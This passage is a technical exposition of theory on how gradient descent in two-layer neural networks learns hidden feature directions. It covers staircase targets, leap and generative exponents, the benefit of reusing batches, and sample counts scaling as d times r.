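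The network's output is no longer zero at this point, so the second gradient depends on the error f∗ − f instead of the label alone. The argument still holds because the output depends only on directions already in the weights, so it contributes almost nothing to the gradient along a new direction.

The general rule uses a growing sequence of spaces U₀, U₁, U₂, …, where U₀ contains only the zero vector. For each choice of values for the coordinates of x in Uₜ, averaging the gradient of f∗ over the remaining coordinates gives the slope of the target's linear part in the directions still missing. The next space, Uₜ₊₁, is the span of Uₜ and all these slopes. A target has the staircase property if Uₜ eventually equals the feature subspace.

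Dandi and colleagues prove in their third theorem that gradient descent with batches of order d follows this sequence. After t steps, every neuron has a component along each direction in Uₜ that does not vanish as d grows. Its components along the hidden directions outside Uₜ remain of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem holds for a fixed number of neurons and steps, and for polynomial activation and target functions where the activation's degree is at least the target's. The output weights must be random because, for exceptional values, the contributions to a new direction could cancel.

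| Target | New after step 1 | New after step 2 | New after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁/3 + 2z₁z₂/3 + z₂z₃ | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
| z₁/3 + 2He₂(z₁)z₂ + z₁z₃ | z₁ | z₂ and z₃ | all found |
| z₁ + z₂z₃ | z₁ | none | none |

In the second target, the slope at a fixed z₁ is 2He₂(z₁) along z₂ and z₁ along z₃. Their ratio changes with z₁, so the slopes span both directions at once. In the third, z₂z₃ has no linear part at any value of z₁, so the sequence of learned directions stops. In simulations of the first two targets with the activation max(0, u) and n = 4d, the network learned the directions in the predicted order.

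Abbe and colleagues introduced staircase functions in 2021 for inputs with binary coordinates. In 2023 they obtained partial results for Gaussian inputs with one example per step. Their Gaussian analysis relied on projections tied to a particular choice of coordinates, and the theorem for large batches avoids such projections.

### Two targets that differ by one sign

The choice of coordinates matters in the following pair, which Dandi and colleagues use as their worked example:

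f₋ = z₁ + z₂ + z₁² − z₂²

f₊ = z₁ + z₂ + z₁² + z₂².

Both contain z₁ and z₂ as linear terms, so it may look as if one step would find both directions. It finds only their sum. Rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees and let s = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and t = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are again independent standard Gaussians. Since z₁² − z₂² = (z₁ + z₂)(z₁ − z₂) = 2st and z₁² + z₂² = s² + t²,

f₋ = √2 s + 2st

f₊ = √2 s + s² + t².

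The first step finds s in both cases. For fixed s, f₋ is linear in t with slope 2s, which is nonzero unless s = 0, so the second step finds t. The function f₊ depends on t only through t², whose slope 2t averages to zero for every s, so the direction t stays hidden after any fixed number of steps.

For f₋, the second-step signal's component along t is the average of 2sσ′(αs + ξ), which equals 2α times the average of σ″(αs + ξ). If σ(u) = max(0, u) and ξ has standard deviation c, this is 2α/√(2π(α² + c²)), or 0.56 when α = c = 1. Again ignoring constants, the noise is about √(d/n), or 0.5 when n = 4d. At d = 10,000, two batches of this size contain 80,000 examples. Finding both directions in one step would require subtracting the linear part and then using on the order of a hundred million examples.

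For f₊ the obstacle is time as well as information. The term t² still amplifies a neuron's initial component along t, but that component starts at about 1/√d, and each step with n of order d can multiply it only by a constant factor. It would therefore take about log d steps to reach a constant size. Dandi and colleagues give this number for targets with ℓ = 2 as an educated guess, since their theorem covers only a fixed number of steps.

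The same failure occurs for every target g(z₁) + g(z₂) where g has a linear part. Exchanging z₁ and z₂ reverses the sign of t but leaves the target unchanged, so for each s the target is even in t and has no linear part in t. The staircase therefore never reaches the second direction, whatever the degree of g.

The six-step simulations compared a target with this symmetry to one without it. They used d = 512, p = 256 and the activation function max(0, u), with the output layer refitted after every first-layer step. The symmetric target was the sum of He₁ + He₂/2 + He₄/24 over the two hidden variables. Its gradients still pointed along s at the second step, and further steps did not substantially reduce the test error. The other target was (z₁ − z₁²) + (z₂ + z₂²), which is f₋ with the two variables exchanged. At n = 4d, its gradients turned away from s in the second step, as the theory predicted,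 and further steps reduced the test error.

Another run tested whether the symmetric case only needed more steps. With the target erf(z₁) + erf(z₂), n = d = 8,192 and 100 neurons, the gradients had barely changed direction after six steps. Neither max(0, u) nor erf is a polynomial, so these runs fall outside the third theorem's assumptions, but their results match its predictions.

### Two steps in a wide network

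The staircase theorem assumes a fixed number of neurons. In *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, Moniri and Hassani (2026) analyse two gradient steps when the number of neurons p grows in proportion to n and d. Their targets are sums of functions that each depend on one hidden variable, and their loss leaves out the effect of the network's output on the gradient. The step sizes are of order p^α₁ and p^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2. Each neuron therefore moves only a little, and the learned directions appear as separate singular values of the weight matrix, as in the work of Ba and colleagues.

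After the first step, a neuron's weighted sum contains a small multiple, about p^(α₁−1/2), of ŷ, the linear prediction from the first batch. Expanding σ′ in powers of this multiple gives a series of directions for the second step. The k-th direction is the average of y·ŷ^k·x over the second batch. It contributes a term of size p^(α₂+k(α₁−1/2)) to the weight matrix, so it remains in the limit only if k is at most α₂/(1/2 − α₁). With α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4, the second step adds two new directions, k = 1 and k = 2. If α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2, there are no new directions, and the second step only adds to the direction of the first.

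These formulas provide an independent check on the pair f₋ and f₊. For both targets, ŷ is z₁ + z₂ plus independent noise. After subtracting the mean of f₊, the direction for k = 1 has components (2, −2) along (z₁, z₂) for f₋ and (2, 2) for f₊. The direction for f₋ is perpendicular to the first step's direction, (1, 1), while the direction for f₊ is parallel to it.

A separate singular value does not guarantee a useful direction. Moniri and Hassani proved that, with fresh batches, none of the new directions correlates with a hidden direction whose own function has no linear part. They confirmed that no singular vector aligned with v after two steps for the target He₃(v·x), with d = 14,000, p = 20,000 and 40,000 examples in total. Using the same examples for both steps changed the outcome.

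## Directions that are hard to find, and what reusing data changes

The number of examples gradient descent needs to find a hidden direction depends on how it uses them. The counts below are for a target with one hidden direction and information exponent ℓ, and they omit constant and logarithmic factors.

| Training method | Examples needed | For He₃ with d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One large step | d^ℓ | 10¹² |
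| One new example per step | d^(ℓ−1), or d if ℓ = 1 | 10⁸ |
| One new example per step, smoothed loss | d^(ℓ/2), or d if ℓ = 1 | 10⁶ |
| Several large steps on the same batch | d for most targets | 10⁴ |

As in the previous section, r stays fixed as d grows.

### One example at a time

Online stochastic gradient descent (online SGD) uses each example for one small step, then discards it. Ben Arous and colleagues analysed a version that looks for a single direction v and rescales the weight vector w to length one after every step. If the starting overlap is positive, strong recovery takes slightly more than d examples for ℓ = 1, d log²d for ℓ = 2 and d^(ℓ−1) log²d for ℓ ≥ 3. They also proved nearly matching lower bounds, showing that the overlap tends to zero with far fewer than d examples for ℓ = 1, d log d for ℓ = 2 or d^(ℓ−1) for ℓ ≥ 3.

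*Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) explains these rates with a short calculation. Let m = w·v be the overlap. The gradient from one example has an average component of about m^(ℓ−1) along v, but its length is about √d. A step of size η therefore adds ηm^(ℓ−1) to the overlap, and rescaling w then removes about η²dm/2. With the best η, the net gain per example is about m^(2ℓ−3)/d.

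Treating the number of examples t as continuous gives the equation

dm/dt = m^(2ℓ−3)/d, starting from m = 1/√d.

Its solution reaches a constant overlap after about d/2 examples for ℓ = 1, (d log d)/2 for ℓ = 2 and d^(ℓ−1)/(2ℓ−4) for ℓ ≥ 3. Most of these examples are used at the beginning, while the overlap is still small. For ℓ = 3 and d = 10,000, raising the overlap from 0.01 to 0.02 takes three quarters of all the examples.

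Ben Arous and colleagues call this slow start the search phase. In the descent phase that follows, the overlap grows from a small constant to nearly 1, which takes only about d examples. For ℓ ≥ 2, the descent phase's share of the data therefore tends to zero as d grows.

### The leap of a target with several directions

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) extended these rates to several hidden directions. They write the target as a sum of products of Hermite polynomials and put the products in some order. Each product then has a total degree in the variables that no earlier product contains. The largest of these degrees depends on the order, and the leap of the target is its smallest possible value.

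For example, z₁ + z₁z₂ has leap 1, because z₂ is the only new variable in the second term. The leap of z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ is 2, and the leap of z₁z₂z₃ alone is 3. With a single hidden direction, the leap equals the information exponent.

The leap depends on the choice of coordinates. The target f₊ = z₁ + z₂ + z₁² + z₂² from the previous section has leap 1 in the variables z₁ and z₂. In the rotated variables s and t, it becomes √2 s + s² + t² and has leap 2, which correctly reflects that t is harder to find. Abbe and colleagues therefore suggest a rotation-invariant version of the leap for Gaussian inputs.

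They conjecture that online SGD needs about d^(L−1) steps for a target with leap L, or about d steps if L = 1, except for special values of the coefficients. They prove this for a class of Gaussian targets, with layerwise training and some technical changes to the gradient steps. In this picture, the loss stays on a plateau until the network learns the next group of variables, then drops.

This pattern appeared in a simulation of a network with 100 binary inputs and 300 neurons, with both layers trained together. The target was the sum of z₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 variables, and the network learned the four terms in that order. Simple terms in the target can thus greatly reduce the number of steps needed to learn complicated ones. Under the conjecture, learning the product of six variables alone takes about d⁵ steps, but adding the product of the first three to the target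 reduces this to about d².

### Smoothing the loss

Some methods that use new examples need fewer than d^(ℓ−1) of them. Damian, Nichani and colleagues replaced the loss at w with its average over the points w + λu, rescaled to length one, where u is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. They chose λ as large as d^(1/4), so these points are far from w.

For ℓ = 3, the part of the loss that depends on v is proportional to m³. Apart from a common factor, smoothing replaces m³ with the average of (m + λu·v)³, which is m³ + 3mλ²/d. The signal is the derivative with respect to m, so it grows from 3m² to 3m² + 3λ²/d. With d = 10,000, m = 0.01 and λ = 10, that is an increase from 0.0003 to about 0.03. The noise shrinks by the same common factor and is otherwise unchanged, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises about a hundredfold.

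Smoothing the loss reduces the number of examples needed to about d^(ℓ/2) for ℓ ≥ 3. In simulations with ℓ = 3, 4 and 5 and d from 256 to 8,192, the number of examples needed to reach a squared overlap of 0.5 also grew roughly as d^(ℓ/2).

This rate matches a lower bound for correlational statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages of the form E[y·h(x)], each known up to some error τ. Gradient descent on the squared loss with new examples belongs to this class, because the label appears in the gradient only multiplied by a function of x. Damian, Nichani and colleagues proved that success requires τ to be at most about d^(−ℓ/4), unless the algorithm makes exponentially many queries. An average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n, which suggests, though it does not prove, that n must be at least d^(ℓ/2).

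Abbe and colleagues conjectured that this limit would also apply to training on the same examples repeatedly, with the leap in place of ℓ.

### How a second pass gets around the limit

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues disproved this conjecture in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024). For many targets with a large leap, two gradient steps on the same batch of about d examples are enough to reach a non-vanishing overlap.

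To see why, consider one neuron with output weight a. The first step moves its weights from w to w′. The new weighted sum for training example i is

w′·xᵢ = w·xᵢ + (ηa/n)‖xᵢ‖² yᵢσ′(w·xᵢ) + (ηa/n) Σⱼ yⱼσ′(w·xⱼ) xⱼ·xᵢ,

where the last sum runs over all other examples j. Since ‖xᵢ‖² is about d, the middle term is close to c·yᵢσ′(w·xᵢ), with c = ηad/n. It does not shrink as d grows if n is proportional to d. The inner products xⱼ·xᵢ have random signs and sizes of about √d, so the last term acts like noise of order one.

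The neuron's response to a training example now depends on that example's label, even if w′ still has almost no overlap with the feature subspace. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues call this "hidden progress". The response to a new example lacks the term that creates this dependence, because the new example's label played no part in the first step.

The second gradient weights each input by yᵢσ′(w′·xᵢ), which is a nonlinear function of the label. Let z = v·x, let u be the part of the weighted sum that does not depend on the label, and treat the factor σ′(w·xᵢ) as a constant absorbed into c. The gradient's component along v is then approximately

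E[yσ′(u + cy)z] = E[σ′(u)]E[yz] + cE[σ″(u)]E[y²z] + (c²/2)E[σ‴(u)]E[y³z] + …

With new examples, only the term with E[yz] would be present. Reusing the same examples makes the gradient point toward v if any power of the label correlates with z, apart from accidental cancellations.

### He₃ as an example

Let y = He₃(z) = z³ − 3z. The averages of yz and y²z are both zero, but

E[y³z] = E[z¹⁰ − 9z⁸ + 27z⁶ − 27z⁴] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

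The third term of the expansion therefore reveals the hidden direction. The direction is also easier to find from the squared label, because squaring lowers the information exponent from 3 to 2, as E[y²(z² − 1)] = 42 − 6 = 36 is nonzero. Cubing the label lowers the exponent to 1.

A simpler explanation is that z³ − 3z exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, so a label above 2 always comes from an input far out in the direction of v. Averaging only the inputs with such labels gives an estimate of v. With d = 10,000 and 100,000 examples, about 2,275 labels exceed 2. The average of their inputs has a component of about 2.4 along v and a random error of length 2.1, so its overlap with v is about 0.75.

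This probably explains why Moniri and Hassani's result for He₃ changed when both steps used the same examples.

### What two steps can find

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues prove a theorem for batches with a fixed ratio n/d. A direction v in the feature subspace is learnable in two steps if E[F(y)(v·x)] is nonzero for some polynomial F. The first layer then spans all such directions, given enough neurons and a suitable step size and weight penalty. If this expectation is zero for every direction in the feature subspace and every analytic function F, the first layer's overlap with the subspace tends to zero after any fixed number of steps.

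The positive result requires a smooth activation function whose derivatives at zero are all nonzero. This excludes max(0, u), although simulations with that function agreed with the theory. To handle weights that depend on every training example, the proof uses dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that describes the limit of large d through a small set of random processes, one for the weights and one for the neurons' weighted sums.

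In simulations with d = 5,000, n = 15,000 and one neuron, two steps on the same batch gave a clearly nonzero overlap for He₃, but steps on new batches gave none. Neither method made progress on He₄ because it is an even function, so z and −z give the same label and no function of the label can correlate with z.

The same obstacle remains for f₊, which is even in t. Simulations with a target of the form g(z₁) + g(z₂) confirmed this, as the two neurons learned only the direction of z₁ + z₂, with or without data reuse. For another target with leap 3, however, the network found the second direction in two steps when data was reused.

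The effect does not require a large batch. In *Repetita Iuvant*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) processed each example twice in a row and also got around the correlational limit. They found a similar effect in ordinary SGD with several passes over the data, where other examples come between uses of the same one. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) showed that reuse lets a network learn single-index polynomials with about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

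Dandi, Troiani and colleagues suggest that real training may resemble reuse even in a single pass, because real datasets contain many similar examples.

### The generative exponent

Reusing data gives gradient descent access to functions of the label, so the information exponent of y is no longer the right measure of difficulty. In 2024, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues introduced a replacement, the generative exponent, which is the lowest information exponent of T(y) over all functions T.

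The generative exponent of He₃ is 1, as the cubed label shows. For an even function it is at least 2, because T(y) is also even. He₄ has information exponent 4, but its generative exponent is 2, the same as for z², because the average of He₄(z)²(z² − 1) is 192, which is nonzero.

Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* that nearly all single-index targets fall into two groups. Targets without a symmetry typically have exponent 1, and an efficient method can reach a nonzero overlap at any fixed ratio n/d. Targets that are even functions typically have exponent 2 and need n/d to exceed a threshold, but the number of examples needed is still proportional to d.

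Two results from 2025 extend this to several directions. Damian, Lee and Bruna studied a sequence of spectral estimates, which find directions from the eigenvectors of label-weighted matrices. They proved that this method needs a number of examples proportional to d for generic targets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues proved that a standard two-layer network, trained layer by layer, learns a broad class of targets with generative exponent 2 from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

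The targets that remain hard have a generative exponent κ above 2. For single-index targets, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved that statistical-query algorithms, which can query the average of any function of x and y, need at least about d^(κ/2) examples. As with the earlier bound, errors in the query answers represent the effect of having a finite number of examples.

Most known targets of this kind depend on exact cancellations between Hermite coefficients, and a small change to the target makes it easier to learn. Parities are an important exception. If the label y is the sign of z₁z₂z₃, it takes only two values, so every function of it is a constant plus a multiple of y, and no transformation can lower its exponent from 3. If the label is the product z₁z₂z₃ itself, its square has a quadratic part, so the exponent is 2.

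### Easy and hard directions

The results above give the power of d but usually not the constant in front of it. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) calculates the ratio n/d at which gradient descent should start to find directions with a symmetry. In its setting, gradient descent trains the first layer of a two-layer network on the same n examples throughout, and n/d stays fixed as d grows.

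They divide the feature subspace into an easy part and a hard part. The hard part is the largest subspace along which the average of z is zero even given the label y and the easy components of z. In f₊, for example, s is easy and t is hard, because y and s determine t² but not the sign of t. In f₋ = √2 s + 2st, both directions are easy, because y and s determine t. A direction can be hard in this sense and still need no more than order d examples.

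The earlier result on reuse shows that a network can learn the easy directions in a fixed number of steps, but Montanari and Wang proved that its weights remain almost perpendicular to the hard directions after any fixed number of steps. The previous negative theorem covered only targets whose directions are all hard.

### A change in the curvature of the loss

Once the network has learned the easy directions, the gradient becomes small, and further progress depends on the curvature of the training loss, which the Hessian describes. The loss curves downward along any eigenvector of the Hessian with a negative eigenvalue, so moving along it lowers the loss.

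For one neuron, the Hessian is

H = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ depends on the label yᵢ and the neuron's current weighted sum. Most of its eigenvalues form a continuous bulk. Montanari and Wang proved that there is a threshold for n/d above which a negative eigenvalue separates from the bulk and its eigenvector has a nonvanishing component in the hard subspace. Below the threshold, none of the lowest eigenvectors has such a component.

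A simple case shows why the threshold exists. Suppose the target is y = z², the weights start extremely close to zero, and the activation is quadratic near zero. Montanari and Wang use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond. Apart from a constant factor, gᵢ is then −min(yᵢ, 1). With unlimited data, the curvature is −E[min(z², 1)z²] = −0.91 along the hidden direction and −E[min(z², 1)] = −0.52 in every other direction. With finite data, the eigenvalues for the other directions spread out around −0.52. The hidden direction stands out only if n/d is large enough to keep this spread smaller than the gap between the two values.

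In general, gᵢ depends on weights that gradient descent has already fitted to the same examples. The proof uses the fact that a fixed number of steps depend on the input data only through a few linear combinations. The rest of the data still behaves like a new Gaussian sample, so the Hessian equals one built from independent data plus a low-rank matrix. This matrix does not change the bulk, but it can add separate eigenvalues.

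The theorem covers a single neuron and very wide networks, where the width grows after d. The case of a small, fixed number of neurons greater than one remains open. The version for large training times also assumes that the equations describing gradient descent converge.

### Phase retrieval with one neuron

Montanari and Wang tested the predicted thresholds on noiseless phase retrieval, in which the label is y = z² and the only hidden direction is hard. The best known efficient methods achieve weak recovery when n/d exceeds 1/2, and no method can achieve it below this ratio. Their network was a single GeLU neuron, whose activation function is u times the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below u.

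The predicted threshold rises during early training, from 4.35 at the random starting weights to 5.85 after ten steps. Extrapolating to long training times gives about 6.0, twelve times the ratio that the best methods need. At d = 10,000, that means about 60,000 examples instead of 5,000.

The simulations used d from 1,000 to 4,000, with 60 runs per setting and up to 1,000 gradient steps. The share of runs that reached an overlap of 0.5 rose sharply near n/d = 6. When the same neuron started from the best spectral estimate, it succeeded at about one-fifth of that ratio. For a different activation function, 9(1 − exp(−u²/9)), the predicted threshold of 3.6 also agreed with the simulations.

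The gap arises because training from a random start amounts to a spectral method with poorly chosen weights on the examples. The best spectral method can weight the examples by any function of the label, but in the network, the loss, the activation function and the earlier gradient steps determine the example weights gᵢ.

The link between the Hessian and learning is a hypothesis. Negative curvature should amplify a neuron's small component along a hard direction to a constant size in about log d steps, by the same reasoning as for f₊. But the theorems describe the Hessian only after a number of steps that does not grow with d, and in February 2026 Montanari and Wang listed a proof for the longer time scale as an open problem. Their simulations support the hypothesis, but log d is small at the dimensions they simulated, so the two phases of training overlap. The overlap could allow a network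 to learn somewhat below the predicted threshold.

### Delayed generalisation

The same two phases could explain grokking, in which a network first fits its training data and only much later performs well on new data. In phase retrieval, the neuron cannot learn the hidden direction in the first few steps, but it can reduce the training loss by fitting individual examples. The test loss falls only after the negative curvature has turned the weights toward the hidden direction.

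With d = 5,000 and a GeLU neuron, the timing depended on n/d as this account predicts:

- at n/d = 5, below the threshold, the overlap stayed near zero throughout training;
- at n/d = 10, the neuron found the direction after about 300 steps;
- at n/d = 15, it took about 100 steps;
- at n/d = 50, learning was fast, with almost no gap between training and test loss.

The delay grows near the threshold because the informative eigenvalue is barely separated from the bulk there. Far above the threshold, the neuron has too many examples to overfit much. These experiments used a single neuron and a target with a symmetry, so they do not establish that grokking in larger networks has the same cause.

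### Noise and the number of directions

Even among targets with generative exponent 2, the constant multiplying d can vary greatly. Defilippis and colleagues start from a known formula for the ratio n/d at which efficient recovery of an even single-index target becomes possible:

d/n = E[(E[z² − 1 | y])²].

The inner average measures how much information the label gives about z². In noiseless phase retrieval, the label determines z² exactly, so the right side is E[(z² − 1)²] = 2 and the threshold is n/d = 1/2.

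Suppose that y = √λ σ(z) + ξ, where σ is an even function, ξ is standard Gaussian noise and λ is small. Expanding the inner average in powers of √λ gives terms proportional to λ^(β/2) E[σ(z)^β(z² − 1)] for β = 1, 2, 3, .... The noise sensitivity exponent β∗ is the smallest β for which this expectation is nonzero. The square of the expansion has a leading term of order λ^β∗, so the threshold for n/d grows as λ^(−β∗). With unlimited computation, the threshold would grow only as 1/λ.

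β∗ is 1 for He₂. It is 2 for He₄ because He₄ has no quadratic part but its square does. With λ = 0.01, the thresholds are of order 100d examples for He₂ and 10,000d for He₄. Defilippis and colleagues showed that β∗ is at most 2 for every polynomial of degree below 20. Their theorem concerns approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that is optimal among a broad class of first-order methods, and the theorem does not rule out every efficient algorithm.

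The same exponent appears without strong noise when the target has many hidden directions. Let y be the sum of σ(z₁), …, σ(zᵣ) divided by √r, plus small noise. For z₁, the other r − 1 terms behave like Gaussian noise, and the signal strength is λ = 1/r. Defilippis and colleagues proved that, for even σ, the algorithm needs on the order of d·r^β∗ examples in a limit where r grows after d. When β∗ = 1, this is d·r, the same scaling as the first-stage count for growing r.

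If σ is not even, the sum z₁ + … + zᵣ is usually easy to find, but separating the individual directions is hard. Calculations from statistical physics suggest that separating them takes about d·r examples when β∗ = 1. For β∗ above 1, the calculations suggest that the algorithm cannot separate them with far fewer than d·r^(3/2) examples, although about d·r would be enough with unlimited computation. For example, erf has β∗ = 2 because it has no quadratic part but its square does. Defilippis and colleagues did not prove these predictions, and they left open whether the required number of examples is again d·r^β∗.

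## Why a growing subspace needs about d times r samples

A fixed r can change only the constant factor in the sample count. If r grows with d as r = d^ε, it also affects how the count scales with d. For targets whose quadratic part is equally strong in every hidden direction, gradient descent needs about d·r = d^(1+ε) examples to find the feature subspace.

The estimate of d·r samples comes from counting unknowns. The matrix W∗ has d·r entries, which is a million if d = 10,000 and r = 100. Specifying only the subspace takes slightly fewer numbers, r(d − r) = 990,000. Each example supplies one label, so finding all these numbers should take on the order of d·r examples. Dandi and colleagues begin their heuristic argument with this count. They call d·r the expected information-theoretic scaling for strong recovery, but they do not prove that strong recovery requires that many examples.

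The count also does not show that gradient descent succeeds with d·r examples. For example, the target He₃(v·x) has only d unknowns, but online SGD needs about d² examples to find v. Directions that affect the label weakly are also harder to find than those that affect it strongly, and the count leaves this out. Comparing signal with noise accounts for both problems.

### The signal in each direction

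The simplest hierarchical target with equal weights has the identity as its outer function and He₂ as its polynomial:

y = (He₂(z₁) + … + He₂(zᵣ))/√(2r).

Dividing by √(2r) gives the label a variance of 1 for every r. As in the gradient expansion for fixed r, the quadratic part acts through the target's average Hessian H. By Stein's lemma, applied twice, H is the average of y(xxᵀ − I), where I is the identity matrix. For this target,

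H = √(2/r) W∗ᵀW∗.

The matrix W∗ᵀW∗ projects a vector onto the feature subspace. H therefore has r eigenvalues equal to √(2/r), one for each hidden direction, and its other d − r eigenvalues are zero. The r terms of the target share a total variance of 1, so each has variance 1/r and typical size 1/√r.

A nonlinear outer function g∗ changes only the constant, as long as its average slope is not zero. When r is large, a single hidden variable changes h∗ by only about 1/√r, so the label changes almost linearly, with slope g∗′(h∗). To leading order, H is the matrix above multiplied by the average slope. A cubic part in Pₖ, as in the running example He₂ + He₃, adds to the label's variance but not to H at this order.

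The natural estimate of H is the average of yⱼ(xⱼxⱼᵀ − I) over n examples. Each entry has a random error of about 1/√n, and a d × d symmetric matrix of independent errors of this size has eigenvalues up to about 2√(d/n). By a standard result on random matrices, the leading eigenvectors start to align with the hidden directions when √(2/r) exceeds √(d/n), or equivalently when n > dr/2. Above this threshold, the squared overlap of these eigenvectors with the feature subspace is about 1 − dr/(2n). With d = 10,000 and r = 100, the threshold is 500,000 examples. A million examples give a squared overlap of 0.5, and ten million give 0.95.

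If g∗ is even, its average slope is zero. For y = h∗² − 1, for example, the eigenvalues of H are of order 1/r instead of 1/√r, and the same comparison gives about d·r² examples.

### One neuron over many steps

Gradient descent uses this matrix only through the product Hw, which is the signal a neuron with weights w receives, up to constants, plus noise. A random w has an initial overlap of about √(r/d) with the subspace, so Hw has a length of about 1/√r times √(r/d), which is 1/√d. A larger r shrinks the eigenvalues but increases the initial overlap by the same factor, so the length of Hw doesn't depend on r.

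As when r is fixed, the gradient noise obscuring this signal is about √(d/n), so one large step still needs about d² examples. With only d·r examples (a million in the case above), the neuron's overlap after such a step would be roughly 0.1, about the same as before it.

Smaller steps keep the initial weights, so the signal can build on itself. Let m be the neuron's overlap and let the step size be η√r, where the factor √r offsets the 1/√r in the eigenvalues. Without noise, a step followed by rescaling w to length one changes m to approximately

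m + ηc·m(1 − m²),

where the constant c depends on the Hermite coefficients of the target and the activation function. While m is small, each step multiplies it by 1 + ηc. To reach a constant size it must grow by a factor of about √(d/r), so the number of steps is proportional to log(d/r). With d = 10,000, r = 100 and ηc = 0.2, the overlap passes 0.5 after ten steps and 0.9 after sixteen.

The noise determines how large each batch must be. One step adds a random vector of length η√r · √(d/n) = η√(dr/n) to the weights. Unless n is well above d·r, this vector is comparable in length to the weights, and rescaling shrinks the overlap again. The noise inside the feature subspace has length η√r · √(r/n), which must stay below the initial overlap √(r/d). This also requires n to exceed d·r.

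The higher-degree parts of the target matter less when r is large. Even a neuron that lies entirely in the feature subspace spreads over all r hidden directions, so its component along each is only about 1/√r. The cubic part acts through the squares of these components, so its effect stays smaller than that of the quadratic part by a factor of about √r throughout training. When r is fixed, the cubic effect can become comparable once the overlap is large. The quadratic part amplifies all r components at the same rate, so each neuron keeps its initial random direction within the subspace.

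### What the theorem proves

Part (i) of the main theorem by Dandi and colleagues makes this argument rigorous. Their network has three layers, but while the first layer trains, the second layer is the identity matrix and the output weights all equal 1. The first layer therefore trains exactly as it would in a two-layer network with the activation σ(σ(u)), so this part of the theorem also applies to two-layer networks.

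The inputs are Gaussian, r = d^ε with ε between 0 and 1, and each training step uses a new batch of about d^(1+ε+δ) examples, where δ can be any small positive number. The loss is the correlation loss, −y·f(x), so the gradient doesn't depend on the network's output and the neurons evolve independently. Each step removes the part of the gradient parallel to w, updates w using the rest, and rescales w to length one. The step size grows as √r, apart from a factor that depends on the width. The number of neurons is about d^(kε+δ′), where k is the degree of Pₖ and δ′ is larger than δ.

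The theorem has these conditions on the target and the activation function:

- The weights a∗ all equal 1.
- The outer function g∗ has information exponent 1, so its linear part is not zero, and it has no Hermite parts of degree 2 to k.
- The polynomial Pₖ has information exponent 2: its linear part is zero, but its quadratic part is not.
- The activation σ is analytic but not a polynomial, grows no faster than the fourth power, has a nonzero slope at zero and contains Hermite parts of every degree from 2 to k.
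- The composed activation σ(σ(u)) has no linear Hermite part, and its quadratic coefficient has the same sign as that of Pₖ.

With high probability, a number of steps bounded by a power of log d then gives

W = ZW∗ + an error that tends to zero,

where the rows of Z are independent random vectors of length one with r entries. This form matters for fitting the output weights. The detailed version of the theorem is slightly weaker, since it stops each neuron at a fixed overlap, which can be any number below 1. Reaching that overlap takes on the order of log d steps. The total number of examples is therefore d·r times a factor that is smaller than any fixed power of d if δ is small enough.

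The exponents of g∗ and Pₖ determine the size of the signal, and with fresh batches, larger exponents make learning much slower. The sign condition is necessary because all output weights are positive. If the signs differed, ηc would be negative and the neurons would turn away from the feature subspace. Without the two conditions on σ(σ(u)), Dandi and colleagues still expect the network to recover the subspace, but unevenly across neurons.

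The paper excludes degrees 2 to k from g∗ and describes this as a technical condition that arises from the equal weights. The condition rules out the paper's running example because, for k = 3, it forbids a cubic part in g∗, and tanh has one.

Unequal weights would make a neuron's components grow at different rates during training. If term i of the target has weight a∗ᵢ, the corresponding eigenvalue of H is proportional to a∗ᵢ/√r, so the eigenvalues differ in size and may differ in sign. In the time a neuron's component along one direction grows tenfold, its component along a direction with half the weight grows only about threefold. Dandi and colleagues argue that the same sample count should hold in general, because the algorithm does not rely on the weights being equal, but their proof does not cover unequal weights.

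They also state that part (i) extends to targets that depend on several sums h₁, h₂, … instead of one. The target sign(h₁h₂h₃) still violates the condition on the exponent, because its lowest Hermite part has degree 3 in these sums.

### A linear term reveals one direction first

Pₖ excludes a linear part, which usually makes a target easier to learn but here would help find only one direction. If Pₖ = He₁ + He₂, the r linear terms in h∗ combine into a single variable, s = (z₁ + … + zᵣ)/√r, which has variance 1, while the quadratic terms remain spread over r directions. The average of yx therefore has a length of order one for every r, and about d examples are enough to find s. The other directions still need about dr examples.

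A step that is large enough for the quadratic part is far too large for the linear part. With step size η√r, the linear part moves every neuron by about η√r along s, while the quadratic part moves a neuron by only about η√(r/d). For r = 100 and d = 10,000, these movements are 10η and 0.1η. After rescaling, nearly all neurons point along s, and the network computes little more than a function of one variable.

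Further steps do not reveal the missing directions through the staircase property. With equal weights, the symmetry argument for g(z₁) + g(z₂) extends to any number of directions. At a fixed value of s, a linear part in the missing directions would need the same coefficient on every hidden variable. Only the direction of s has equal coefficients, so there is no such linear part.

One remedy is again to subtract an estimate of the linear part from the labels. Another is to use an activation function with no linear Hermite part, which removes this term from the expected gradient. The condition on σ(σ(u)) has this effect, but the proof also requires Pₖ to have no linear part in the Hermite expansion of the target.

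### Feature learning as a spectral method

The eigenvectors of a label-weighted matrix and the growth of individual neurons lead to the same sample count because small steps approximate a spectral method. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, develop this connection into a theory of feature learning. They start a network with very small weights, much smaller in the later layers than in the earlier ones, and train it layer by layer. At first, the output is negligible and only the first two terms in the Taylor expansion of σ′ matter. A gradient step then changes the first-layer weights of a neuron by approximately

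η(c₀û + c₁Ĉw),

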